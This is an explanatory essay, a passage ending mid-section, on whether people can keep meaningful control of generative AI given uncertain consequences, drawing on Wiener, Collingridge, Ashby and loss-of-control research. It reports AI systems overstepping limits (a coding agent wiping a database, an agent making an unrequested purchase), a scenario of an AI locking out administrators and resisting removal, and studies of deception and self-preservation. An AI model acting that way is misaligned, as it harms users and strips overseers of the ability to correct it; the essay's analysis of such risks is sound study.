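# Can humans keep meaningful control over generative AI when its consequences are uncertain?

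## What control, generative AI and uncertain consequences mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content after learning patterns from very large amounts of data. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in 2022. The leading systems are "general-purpose", meaning they can do many kinds of task, including ones their makers did not plan for. Almost a billion people were using such systems by the end of 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

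Companies, governments and ordinary users all want to steer generative AI systems, but none of them can fully predict what the systems will do or what will follow from their use. Whether people can still control the systems is partly a question of fact, but it also depends on what control means and on what exactly people do not know.

### How developers make a generative model, and who uses it

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. The developer of a generative model starts instead with a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During "pre-training", the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Language models typically learn to predict the next word at this stage. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or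 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In "post-training", the developer refines the model by training it further on examples from a particular field and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify as correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

Klenk's *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) recounts how language models began to translate, summarise and compose text as developers made them larger, without explicit instruction for those tasks. Researchers often call such abilities "emergent", but *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) separates three claims that go under that word: sharp improvements as a model or its training data grow, abilities for which nobody specifically trained the model, and internal "world models" that form as a by-product of predicting text. The claims about new abilities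 hold only if the ability is general, absent from simpler models and not a product of memorised training data. That is hard to establish when the data include a large part of the internet, because a developer who is surprised by an ability may not have known what the data contained.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers firmer evidence from a narrower experiment. It compares small language models of the same size that differed in their random seed, the arbitrary numbers from which a training run starts. On a simple repetition task, some of the smallest models never acquired the ability. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten models did, but when it appeared in training still varied from run to run. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and greater size made the ability more dependable. Still, the training recipe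 alone did not determine when the ability would appear or, in the smallest models, whether it would, so developers have to test to find out.

A model is also different from a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Other systems are AI agents, which use a model to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Often one company develops the model and another, the deployer, uses it in a product. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot may run on a technology firm's model, and the shop's customers may ask it questions that neither company anticipated.

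Each party in this chain knows different things. The developer knows the training data and test results, and keeps much of both private. The deployer knows its own customers, and only the user knows what she will do with the answer. A small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in all the products that depend on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is hard for developers or regulators to track everything a single model supports.

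### What people do not know

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known" (quoted in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, 2020). Under uncertainty it is not known, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) draws on the sociologist Brian Wynne to add another category, ignorance, where people do not know what they do not know.

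Errors in medical advice are close to being a measurable risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions. A clinic could use a figure like that to decide how many answers a doctor should check, provided its patients ask questions like those in the study.

The possibility that generative AI will help people make weapons is an example of uncertainty, because the outcome can be described but there is no record of past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

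Examples of ignorance have to come from hindsight, because a consequence that someone can describe is no longer unknown. Researchers who fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Before that study, a developer who made a chatbot friendlier and looked only at the test scores might never have listed these errors as a danger.

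How much of generative AI falls under ignorance is debatable. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that regulators of a new drug often know what could go wrong and where to look for it, whereas the most advanced AI brings harms that nobody has yet imagined. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) criticizes laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which sort AI by level of risk, because "risk" is the wrong word for systems whose harms and probabilities are both unknown, as it says is true of some. This criticism is fair for the friendly chatbot but too sweeping to apply to the medical error rate.

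The categories also shift as people act. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* warns that ignorance grows as people make more commitments based on what they already know. A clinic that reorganised its work around a chatbot because it trusted the 19% figure would expose itself to effects the study never looked for.

What people are unsure about matters as much as how much they know. AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, show the difference between uncertainty about what a system will say and uncertainty about how it will affect people. Even if a developer could predict every reply its companion would give, it would still not know what a year of those conversations does to a person. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness and emotional dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect.

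Even if researchers knew how generative AI affects people, that knowledge would not settle which effects are wrong. Klenk describes a woman in a café who confides in a chatbot as she would in an old friend. If she is content, people can still disagree about whether anything is wrong, and measuring her loneliness would not resolve the disagreement. People also disagree about who deserves credit for AI-assisted writing and about where persuasion becomes manipulation. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, the decision analyst Simon French classifies doubts about values as uncertainty "about ourselves", separate from uncertainty about the external world. Better testing can narrow doubts about what a system will do, and long observation can narrow doubts about its effects on people. But people have to debate and decide which effects count as wrongs, and until they do, they have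 no clear goal to guide their control of AI.

### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. The paper starts from what people want, whereas most writing on the subject treats control as something people have over a machine. It gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry despite a splendid harvest.

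Control in this sense has four requirements. For example, a newspaper might translate its articles with a language model and want the translations to be accurate.

- **Goal-setting.** The editors must be able to set this goal and to revise it, for instance by giving up same-hour publication if accuracy proves impossible at that speed.
- **A working control loop.** Someone or something has to notice a mistranslation, decide what to do about it and intervene, then look again to see whether the correction worked.
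- **Enough variety of response.** The paper needs the capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong, which the field of cybernetics calls the law of requisite variety. Two editors who read Finnish cannot check thirty languages.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** The aims of the parts must serve the aim of the whole. A translation contractor that earns a fee per article has a reason to hurry. Chin and colleagues' own example is the Air Canada chatbot that gave customers discounts against company policy.

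The paper also expresses the idea in notation. For a goal *g* and a system *s*, which is whatever someone uses to pursue the goal, *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably reach it, and "no" otherwise. The newspaper is in control *of* a goal *g* if it has a system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes", so it can control the accuracy of its Spanish edition but not of its Finnish one. It is in control without qualification if it only ever takes up pairs of goals and systems that give "yes". Even such a system can fail on a given day, and Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has absolute control.

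Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This weakens their definition, because an organisation can meet it by choosing a less demanding goal. A company whose only goal for its chatbot is to reduce telephone calls may have full control over that goal while the chatbot misinforms its customers. The definition is therefore informative only if we specify whose goals are at stake.

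Chin and colleagues accept this, and in their account control always belongs to someone, at some level. For example, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its drivers steer the trucks and carry the parcels to the door. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

With generative AI, people can easily have control at one level and lack it at another. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter controls that one answer, because she can reject it, edit it or ask again, but she has no say over the next version of the model. Her employer chose the product and the developer decided when to release it, but neither sets how fast such products spread. Klenk notes that generative AI has moved through workplaces and institutions faster than personal computers or the commercial internet did. A developer that holds back a release for more testing may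 lose customers to one that does not. Every company could therefore be setting and achieving its own goals while a public that wanted slower change did not get it. Research, debate and legislation give the public a control loop, but major laws usually take years, while the best models improve from month to month.

Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" require more than reliable results. They also want a system to respond to human reasons and its acts to be traceable to a person who accepts responsibility for them. Chin and colleagues' definition is wider and allows a good deal of delegation. A manager of skilled staff, for example, may have to give up control of details to keep control of a high-level goal.

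### Two ways to lose control, and how badly

If letting go can be part of control, then handing work to an AI system does not in itself mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, takes this view of individuals. Deferring to an AI's advice becomes a problem when, for example, it leaves the person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really her own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole societies. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. This becomes a problem when many delegations, each reasonable, together weaken the institutions through which people could change them.

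The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 survey, calls this kind of outcome "passive" loss of control. People hand important decisions to AI systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to follow, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. This can happen without any AI system aiming for it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose the ability to influence its own future even if AI advances step by step and the systems make no coordinated bid for power. They expect the feedback mechanisms that have sustained human influence to break down as AI displaces people. Their argument is about incentives, and the 2025 survey noted that passive loss of control had received particularly little study.

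In "active" loss of control, the system's own behaviour undermines the people in charge. It might hide what it is doing or make itself hard to shut down, either because someone instructed it to or because training left it with aims that nobody intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the unintended kind, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. People who have stopped paying attention could in principle start again, and their interventions might still work, though dependence on the system may have made intervening harder. A system that resists correction undermines the control loop itself by interfering with people's ability to notice problems and intervene.

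Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence, which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness was that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they exclude the much more capable models released since then.

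"Active" and "passive" describe how control is lost, but official definitions disagree on how much must be lost. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Reports require "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes degrees of loss, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

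| Degree | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A coding system wipes a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain but perhaps at great cost | In a fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal; recovery is slow |
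| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction |

The example of deviation is real, and Stix and colleagues give another, in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They do not count such events as loss of control, but Chin and colleagues would say that the company with the missing data temporarily lost some control over one goal.

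To place the boundaries, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these fell into the bounded class and four, all of them extinctions, into the strict one. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from the threshold for national-level events in a United States government risk assessment.

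The classes help separate a botched purchase from a catastrophe, but the measurement behind them is weak. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that is mild but very hard to undo. Passive loss of control may look like that in its early years. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, but they acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which it happened.

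A gradual loss of control is hardest to notice for people who do not know what to look for, and views differ on how much they need to know. Uuk and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, take the strict view that people cannot reliably control what a system does if they cannot predict it. On that view, generative AI is already partly beyond human control.

Yet a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast. It needs a temperature reading and a heater strong enough for a cold night. Chin and colleagues, who use the thermostat as a running example, cite a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that a good controller must have a model of what it controls. They take this to mean a model of the features necessary for control, which may be far fewer than all of them. A thermostat's designer knew from the start to measure temperature, but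 nobody is yet sure what to measure for a chatbot that millions of people treat as a friend. This leaves open how much one must know about consequences to control them.

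## The argument that ignorance of consequences undermines control

One answer is that people need to know quite a lot about a technology's consequences to keep meaningful control over it, and that with generative AI they often know too little. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To control a system, people have to detect that something is going wrong, judge what to do about it, and act while acting still helps.
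2. Detection, judgement and timely action each require some understanding of the system's consequences.
3. General-purpose AI limits that understanding.
4. People therefore have less control over general-purpose AI than they would have if they understood its consequences better.

Suppose a city's housing office uses a language model to draft replies to tenants, and an official reviews each draft. The model sometimes gives an appeal deadline that is later than the real one. An official who does not know that models invent such details will not check the deadline. If a tenant complains, the official has to judge whether the error was a single slip or one of hundreds before she can decide whether to apologize or search the files for more. Meanwhile, tenants who trusted the later date lose their right to appeal when the real deadline passes, whether or not the official has discovered the error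 by then.

Premise 1 adds a time limit to the control loop. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and how far it holds depends on how well developers can foresee harms before release. Most of the theory concerns premise 2, where the word "some" leaves open how much understanding is enough. The official needs to know that the model is weak on deadlines, but she may not need to know how it produces them. The conclusion is only that ignorance reduces control, since an office that understands little about its model can still stop using it.

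### Wiener's warning and Collingridge's dilemma

The mathematician Norbert Wiener put forward an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He was replying to people who believed that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and who concluded that the makers can always step in. His counterexample was a program that played draughts. Its programmer had fixed the factors it could weigh, such as the value of pieces lost and their mobility, but the program adjusted the weights itself by comparing games won with games lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the programmer.

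Wiener accepted that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. If a machine works faster than people can follow, they may grasp what it did only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall only when it is too late to brake. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients cannot stand up, even if their muscles are sound, because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Wiener thought losing information could be as disabling as paralysis.

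His plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop the machines whenever he likes, yet he may go bankrupt because he learns six months late that he has been making bottles nobody will buy. He lacks one fact about the consequences of running the factory, even though nothing about it is mysterious or especially fast. The factory therefore illustrates premise 2 better than the draughts program, whose programmer could still switch it off and count on it to obey the rules of the game.

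Wiener also saw that experience might never supply the missing knowledge. He thought armies might well use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to learn from. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a way that destroyed the country, if the scoring differed from what the country really wanted.

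Wiener's delays lasted seconds or months, but David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described one that spans a technology's whole development. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can control a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with Collingridge's arguments.

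People therefore lack the information to control a technology early and the power to control it later. Collingridge attributed this lack of power mainly to entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track, because other technologies have come to depend on it. The model would be entrenched in the housing office after a few years if the office had let its letter-writers go and rebuilt its filing system around the model.

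Liebert and Schmidt find three assumptions in Collingridge's dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and note that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for generative AI because a developer may replace a model within months, so each version has its own early phase, in which a fault is fairly easy to correct. Meanwhile, people's dependence on chatbots in general can keep growing across versions. The dilemma therefore applies only weakly to a fault in one model, but much more strongly to the habits and institutions that form around chatbots in general.

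Control may also require less knowledge of consequences than the argument assumes. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much research now starts from a purpose, which people can debate before anyone has seen the consequences. This helps more with a technology built for one job than with a general-purpose model, whose users bring their own purposes. Collingridge himself thought people could escape the dilemma, mainly by choosing technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling read him as saying that experience with similar decisions may also be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when little is known about the technology itself.

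### A proof that ignorance costs control

Wiener and Collingridge reasoned from examples, but the cybernetician Ross Ashby proved a general limit, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a table in which each row is a disturbance, meaning something that might go wrong, and each column is a response available to the regulator, the person or device trying to keep things in order. Each cell gives the outcome of that response to that disturbance. The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a response. Ashby assumed that no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances.

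Suppose the regulator picks one cell in each row and tries to keep the number of different outcomes as low as possible. All the outcomes in a column differ, so it can repeat an outcome only by changing columns. With *c* columns, it can get the same outcome in at most *c* rows, so *r* rows produce at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby's own table had nine disturbances (rows) and three responses (columns), so the regulator could not reduce the number of outcomes below three.

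Suppose the housing office's drafts can contain 12 kinds of fault, and the official can approve, edit or reject each draft. If Ashby's assumption holds, at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes remain, however well she understands the faults. If she can tell only two classes of fault apart, those that make a draft look odd and those that leave it looking fine, she has to treat all the faults in a class alike. She then uses at most two responses, and at least 12/2 = 6 outcomes remain. She has less control, even though all three responses are still available, because she cannot tell when to use each one.

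| What the official can tell apart | Responses she can put to use | Fewest outcomes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 faults | 3 | 4 |
| Two classes of fault | 2 | 6 |
| Nothing | 1 | 12 |

She might hope to do better by guessing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an extended version of the law that covers this case:

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*) − *K*

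Here *H* measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a choice among *n* equally likely things has log₂ *n*. *E* stands for the outcomes, *D* for the disturbances and *R* for the responses. *H*(*R*|*D*) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known, and it is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. *K* is buffering, the amount of disturbance absorbed passively, as when a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather.

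If the 12 faults are equally likely, *H*(*D*) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. Suppose six of them look fine and she approves those drafts, while six look odd and she tosses a coin between editing and rejecting. She then approves half the time and edits and rejects a quarter of the time each, so *H*(*R*) is 1.5 bits. She tosses the coin for half the faults, so *H*(*R*|*D*) is 0.5 bits. Without buffering, at least 3.58 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.58 bits (log₂ 6) remain, the same as if she always edited the odd-looking drafts.

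Ashby also showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* concerns a general who faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's ten million. Even with perfect intelligence, he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Like the general, an official who has to approve drafts faster than she can read them cannot take in enough information to control them fully, whatever her formal powers.

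The proof is sound, but its implications for AI depend on what is in the table. Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", so someone still has to find out what the disturbances are and what each response does to them. His assumption about the columns fails for rejection, which turns all 12 faults into the same outcome, no letter. The official could make every outcome the same by rejecting everything, but then the tenants would get no replies. "Edit" is really many responses, one for each correction she could write, but she has to know what is wrong to choose the right one.

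Counting outcomes also ignores how bad they are. Ashby's regulator succeeds if every outcome falls within an acceptable set, and six harmless outcomes are better than one disaster. A controller doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, although people often quote the law that way. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the counterexample of a bacterium, whose only two actions are to increase or decrease its random movement. These are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complex environment.

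### What the good regulator theorem proves

Chin and colleagues cite the theorem that a good controller must have a model of what it controls. This theorem seems to support premise 2 more directly. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system that produces events with fixed probabilities. The regulator answers each event with a response, possibly chosen at random, and the event and response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the uncertainty of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*).

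The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes met the same event with responses that led to two different outcomes. By using one response more and the other less, it could make the frequencies of the two outcomes more unequal, which always lowers *H*(*Z*). The regulator would then not have been optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without raising *H*(*Z*). The simplest optimal regulator thus has exactly one response for each event. This rule is a mapping *h* from the system's events to the regulator's, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

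This is a weak sense of "model", because a list with one response for each event need not include any predictions or explanations, and it may give the same response to many events. The theorem also covers only the best regulators, so it does not rule out cruder ones that are good enough. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, though these are more complicated than they need to be. The theorem also defines success as keeping outcomes constant, whether or not they are correct, so a housing office that gave every tenant the same wrong deadline would count as perfectly regulated.

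The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of events stay the same or change slowly. This assumption is hard to meet for a product whose developer may replace the model within months and whose users keep finding new uses for it. The theorem still supports a modest reading of premise 2, that an ideal controller has to respond differently to events when the differences between them affect the outcome. For example, the official has to treat a letter with a wrong deadline differently from a letter with the right one. The proof does not require her to understand neural networks or to foresee every consequence.

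### Knowledge that nobody puts together

Often someone else has the knowledge that the controller lacks. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) argues that software organisations regularly fail to act on harms even though their staff together know enough to recognise them. He gives three reasons: each person has only some of the relevant knowledge, the people with the technical knowledge do not see it as an ethical matter, and if they do, colleagues discount what they say.

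His main example is an insurer that builds a program to set prices. A data engineer notices that one step adds neighbourhood data to each customer's risk score, and that these data closely track race and income. The actuaries know that the score will set the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race but are unclear about whether insurers may use proxies for it. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its AI as fair, and the managers know that the company should avoid such proxies. Only someone who knew all five things would see that the company may be discriminating by race while advertising its fairness.

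The engineer's job is to make predictions accurate, so she is likely to see the neighbourhood data as useful. If she does raise a concern, a manager may ask her for one more statistical test, or pass the matter to lawyers who do not understand the program and advise her to proceed with caution. Gogoll contrasts this with the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how markets handle scattered knowledge. When a good is in short supply, its price rises, and buyers cut back without having to know the cause. But a design choice that violates customers' privacy does not raise any price until after the harm has happened.

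Gogoll also expresses the gap as a number. Let *R*(*d*) be the ethically relevant connections in a decision *d*, each linking a fact about how the software works with a fact about how people will use it. Let *U*(*d*) be the ones that reach the decision with enough weight to affect it. The gap is then

*G*(*d*) = 1 − |*U*(*d*)| / |*R*(*d*)|

In his invented example, a decision has ten such connections. For six of them, at least one person has all the necessary facts. Staff recognise three, but only one affects the decision, so the gap is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

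Gogoll's figures support the claim that no single remedy closes the gap, but not his conclusion that a remedy for only one of the three problems brings no net improvement. If colleagues took all three recognised concerns seriously, the gap would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. Even if staff recognised every connection they could see and colleagues acted on all of them, nobody would see the other four out of ten.

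The paper is about software in general, and generative AI probably makes the scattering of knowledge worse, because the knowledge is spread across companies as well as departments. The housing office cannot call a meeting with the people who trained its model. Premise 3 should therefore be read as covering two kinds of missing understanding. Some of it is knowledge that nobody has, which only research or experience can supply. Other people already have the rest, and disclosure could in principle bring it to the person who has to decide. Gogoll adds that the same lack of understanding keeps people from seeing benefits. A developer who knows every detail of a notification system but nothing about the patients who receive the messages cannot see how it might help them recover. If control means reaching one's goals, missing such benefits also reduces control.

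### The stronger claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability does more than reduce control. His reasoning, as Uuk and colleagues describe it, starts from four kinds of control over a system. Under explicit control, the system does literally what people tell it. Under implicit control, it applies basic common sense to the command. Under what Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts on its own view of what people would approve, without waiting for a command.

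A system that obeys instructions literally can be dangerous, as in "The Monkey's Paw", a story Wiener retells in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident. People who delegate every decision to a system give up control. Between these extremes, giving the system more freedom to interpret instructions makes it safer but its behaviour harder to predict. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can fully control a system with some autonomy, because people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict.

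He also offers a short proof that explicit control must sometimes fail, because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders". A human clerk could not fully obey it either, so the proof shows nothing specific to AI. The argument linking control to prediction is more serious, but its strength depends on what one is trying to predict. Wiener's programmer could not predict the next move in a game of draughts, but he could predict that it would be legal. If he wanted only legal moves, he had all the control he needed. Uuk and colleagues accept that a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the aims its developers intend, would remain controllable, and that safety measures might control even a system that is not aligned. Such a system could still surprise people in its details. The thesis is convincing if control means determining everything a system does, but much less so if it means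 keeping the system within certain bounds.

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and co-authors argued mathematically that no checker can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof takes an arbitrary harmless program and builds a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if the original eventually stops, so a perfect checker could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist and the problem is undecidable.

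The result rules out a single method for checking every program, but it does not rule out checking a particular program or a suitably restricted class of programs. If the housing office's system could only choose among 40 letters that a lawyer had approved, someone could check every possible output in an afternoon. A cautious checker could also avoid having to solve Turing's problem by refusing to run any program it failed to verify, though it would reject some harmless ones.

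A language model that writes a reply of limited length always stops, so the construction in the proof does not directly apply to it. Verifying it is still hard in practice, because there are far too many possible prompts to test and whether a reply harms someone depends on facts about the reader that are not in the program. The undecidability result is more relevant to a system that writes and runs its own code, though the developer can still limit which programs it may run and for how long. The proof is therefore a reason to restrict systems so that people can verify them, but it does not show that every useful system is uncontrollable.

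### Controlling without foresight

A thermostat remains an awkward case for premise 2 because it controls a room's temperature without any information about why the room is cooling. Similarly, the housing office could count complaints and successful appeals each week and change its instructions to the model whenever the numbers rose. Engineers correct much ordinary software this way, and nobody in the office would need a theory of how language models go wrong.

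Conant and Ashby call this method error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior, because it cannot start until an error has occurred. Their example is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. A centre in its brain reacts once the blood has cooled, but ordinarily the nerves in its skin sense the cold air first, and the body produces more heat before the blood temperature drops. A regulator that responds to causes in this way can in principle prevent every error, whereas an error-controlled one can only limit them. The difference hardly matters for a thermostat, because half a degree of cooling does no harm.

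When the errors do matter, feedback works only if the harm is visible, develops slowly enough for someone to respond, and is reversible.

People can detect harm only if they measure the right thing. The warmer chatbots described earlier made more errors, but these hardly showed in standard test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have seen no reason to act. The housing office's complaint count can also miss errors, since a tenant who believes a false deadline has no reason to complain until she has missed the real one.

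How fast a harm happens matters relative to how fast people can respond. A coding system can wipe a database before anyone has read its first message. Very slow harms are no easier to deal with, because by the time they show up it is hard to tell what caused them. If people who talk to AI companions grow lonelier over several years, neither they nor the developer can readily separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. Wiener's factory owner also got a signal eventually, but six months late.

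How much harm an error does depends on whether it can be reversed. A cold room can be warmed again without lasting harm, and a bacterium that swims the wrong way can usually turn round. But if a chatbot has already helped someone build a weapon, improving its filter only protects against later attempts.

On this reply, the objection is partly right. People can control generative AI with little foresight where all three conditions hold, as they do in much everyday use, where a mistake might be a clumsy translation or a letter in the wrong tone. Premise 2 is therefore too broad, and should require an understanding of consequences only where feedback would come too late or could not repair the damage.

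Someone still has to know which cases those are. That is knowledge about consequences, but it may be easier to get than a forecast of what the model will do. A company can know that a coding system without permission to delete files cannot wipe the database, even if it cannot predict what the system will try next. Limits on a system's access can therefore make up for some of the understanding people lack.

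### Which premise each position denies

Those who think developers can discover enough about harms before release deny premise 3. Gogoll would accept it for most individual decision-makers but would add that the knowledge is often available elsewhere. The thermostat objection is directed at premise 2, as are two of the proposals for keeping control, in different ways. People who want AI systems that accept correction hold that someone can stop a system on suspicion, without understanding what it was about to cause, provided it does not resist. People who want reversible decisions accept that understanding often comes late and try to make sure that decisions can still be undone when it does.

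Theories of meaningful human control dispute premise 1. They treat noticing and correcting errors as only part of control, which also depends on whether the system responds to human reasons and whether some person can answer for what it does. On these theories, a person can therefore be in control of a system without being able to foresee everything it does, and merely having a stop button may not be enough for control.

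Yampolskiy accepts all three premises but thinks the conclusion is too weak. Advocates of restraint can accept the argument as it stands. They infer that people should use the technology less, or wait, when they understand its consequences poorly and could not undo the harm.

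## Meaningful human control as responsiveness and responsibility

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" as a demand in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics objected that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, and that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies, however well it decides. They also feared that after a wrongful killing there might be nobody who could fairly be held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

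Diplomats and scholars widely agreed that people should keep meaningful control of weapons, but they had no detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop one that engineers could use in design. Other researchers have since applied their account to self-driving cars, surgical robots and diagnostic software. Under this account, a hospital may reliably achieve all its goals with a piece of software and still lack meaningful control over it, if nobody involved understands the software well enough to answer for what it does.

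### From controlling one's actions to controlling machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started by asking when a person has enough control over an action to be responsible for it. They took their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 called the necessary kind of control "guidance control", which has two conditions.

The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that if the person had a strong reason to act differently, she would recognise it and, in a broad enough range of circumstances, act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but be unable to because his phobia would keep him indoors despite almost any reason to leave.

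The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she is still responsible for the result.

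The coin example shows how the theory can extend to machines. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, so responsibility does not depend on a special human power that disappears when a device does part of the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an autonomous system as one part of the process by which people decide and act, and ask whether the whole process responds to reasons and belongs to someone.

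To say more exactly what "responding" means, they borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal, and you go to make coffee. It rains, and the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see him win and switch off. Play then resumes and Federer really does win. Your belief that he is champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. Nozick held that someone who knows a fact must have a true belief that also passes two tests:

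- If the fact were false, she would not believe it.
- If the fact were true, she would believe it, even if other circumstances were somewhat different.

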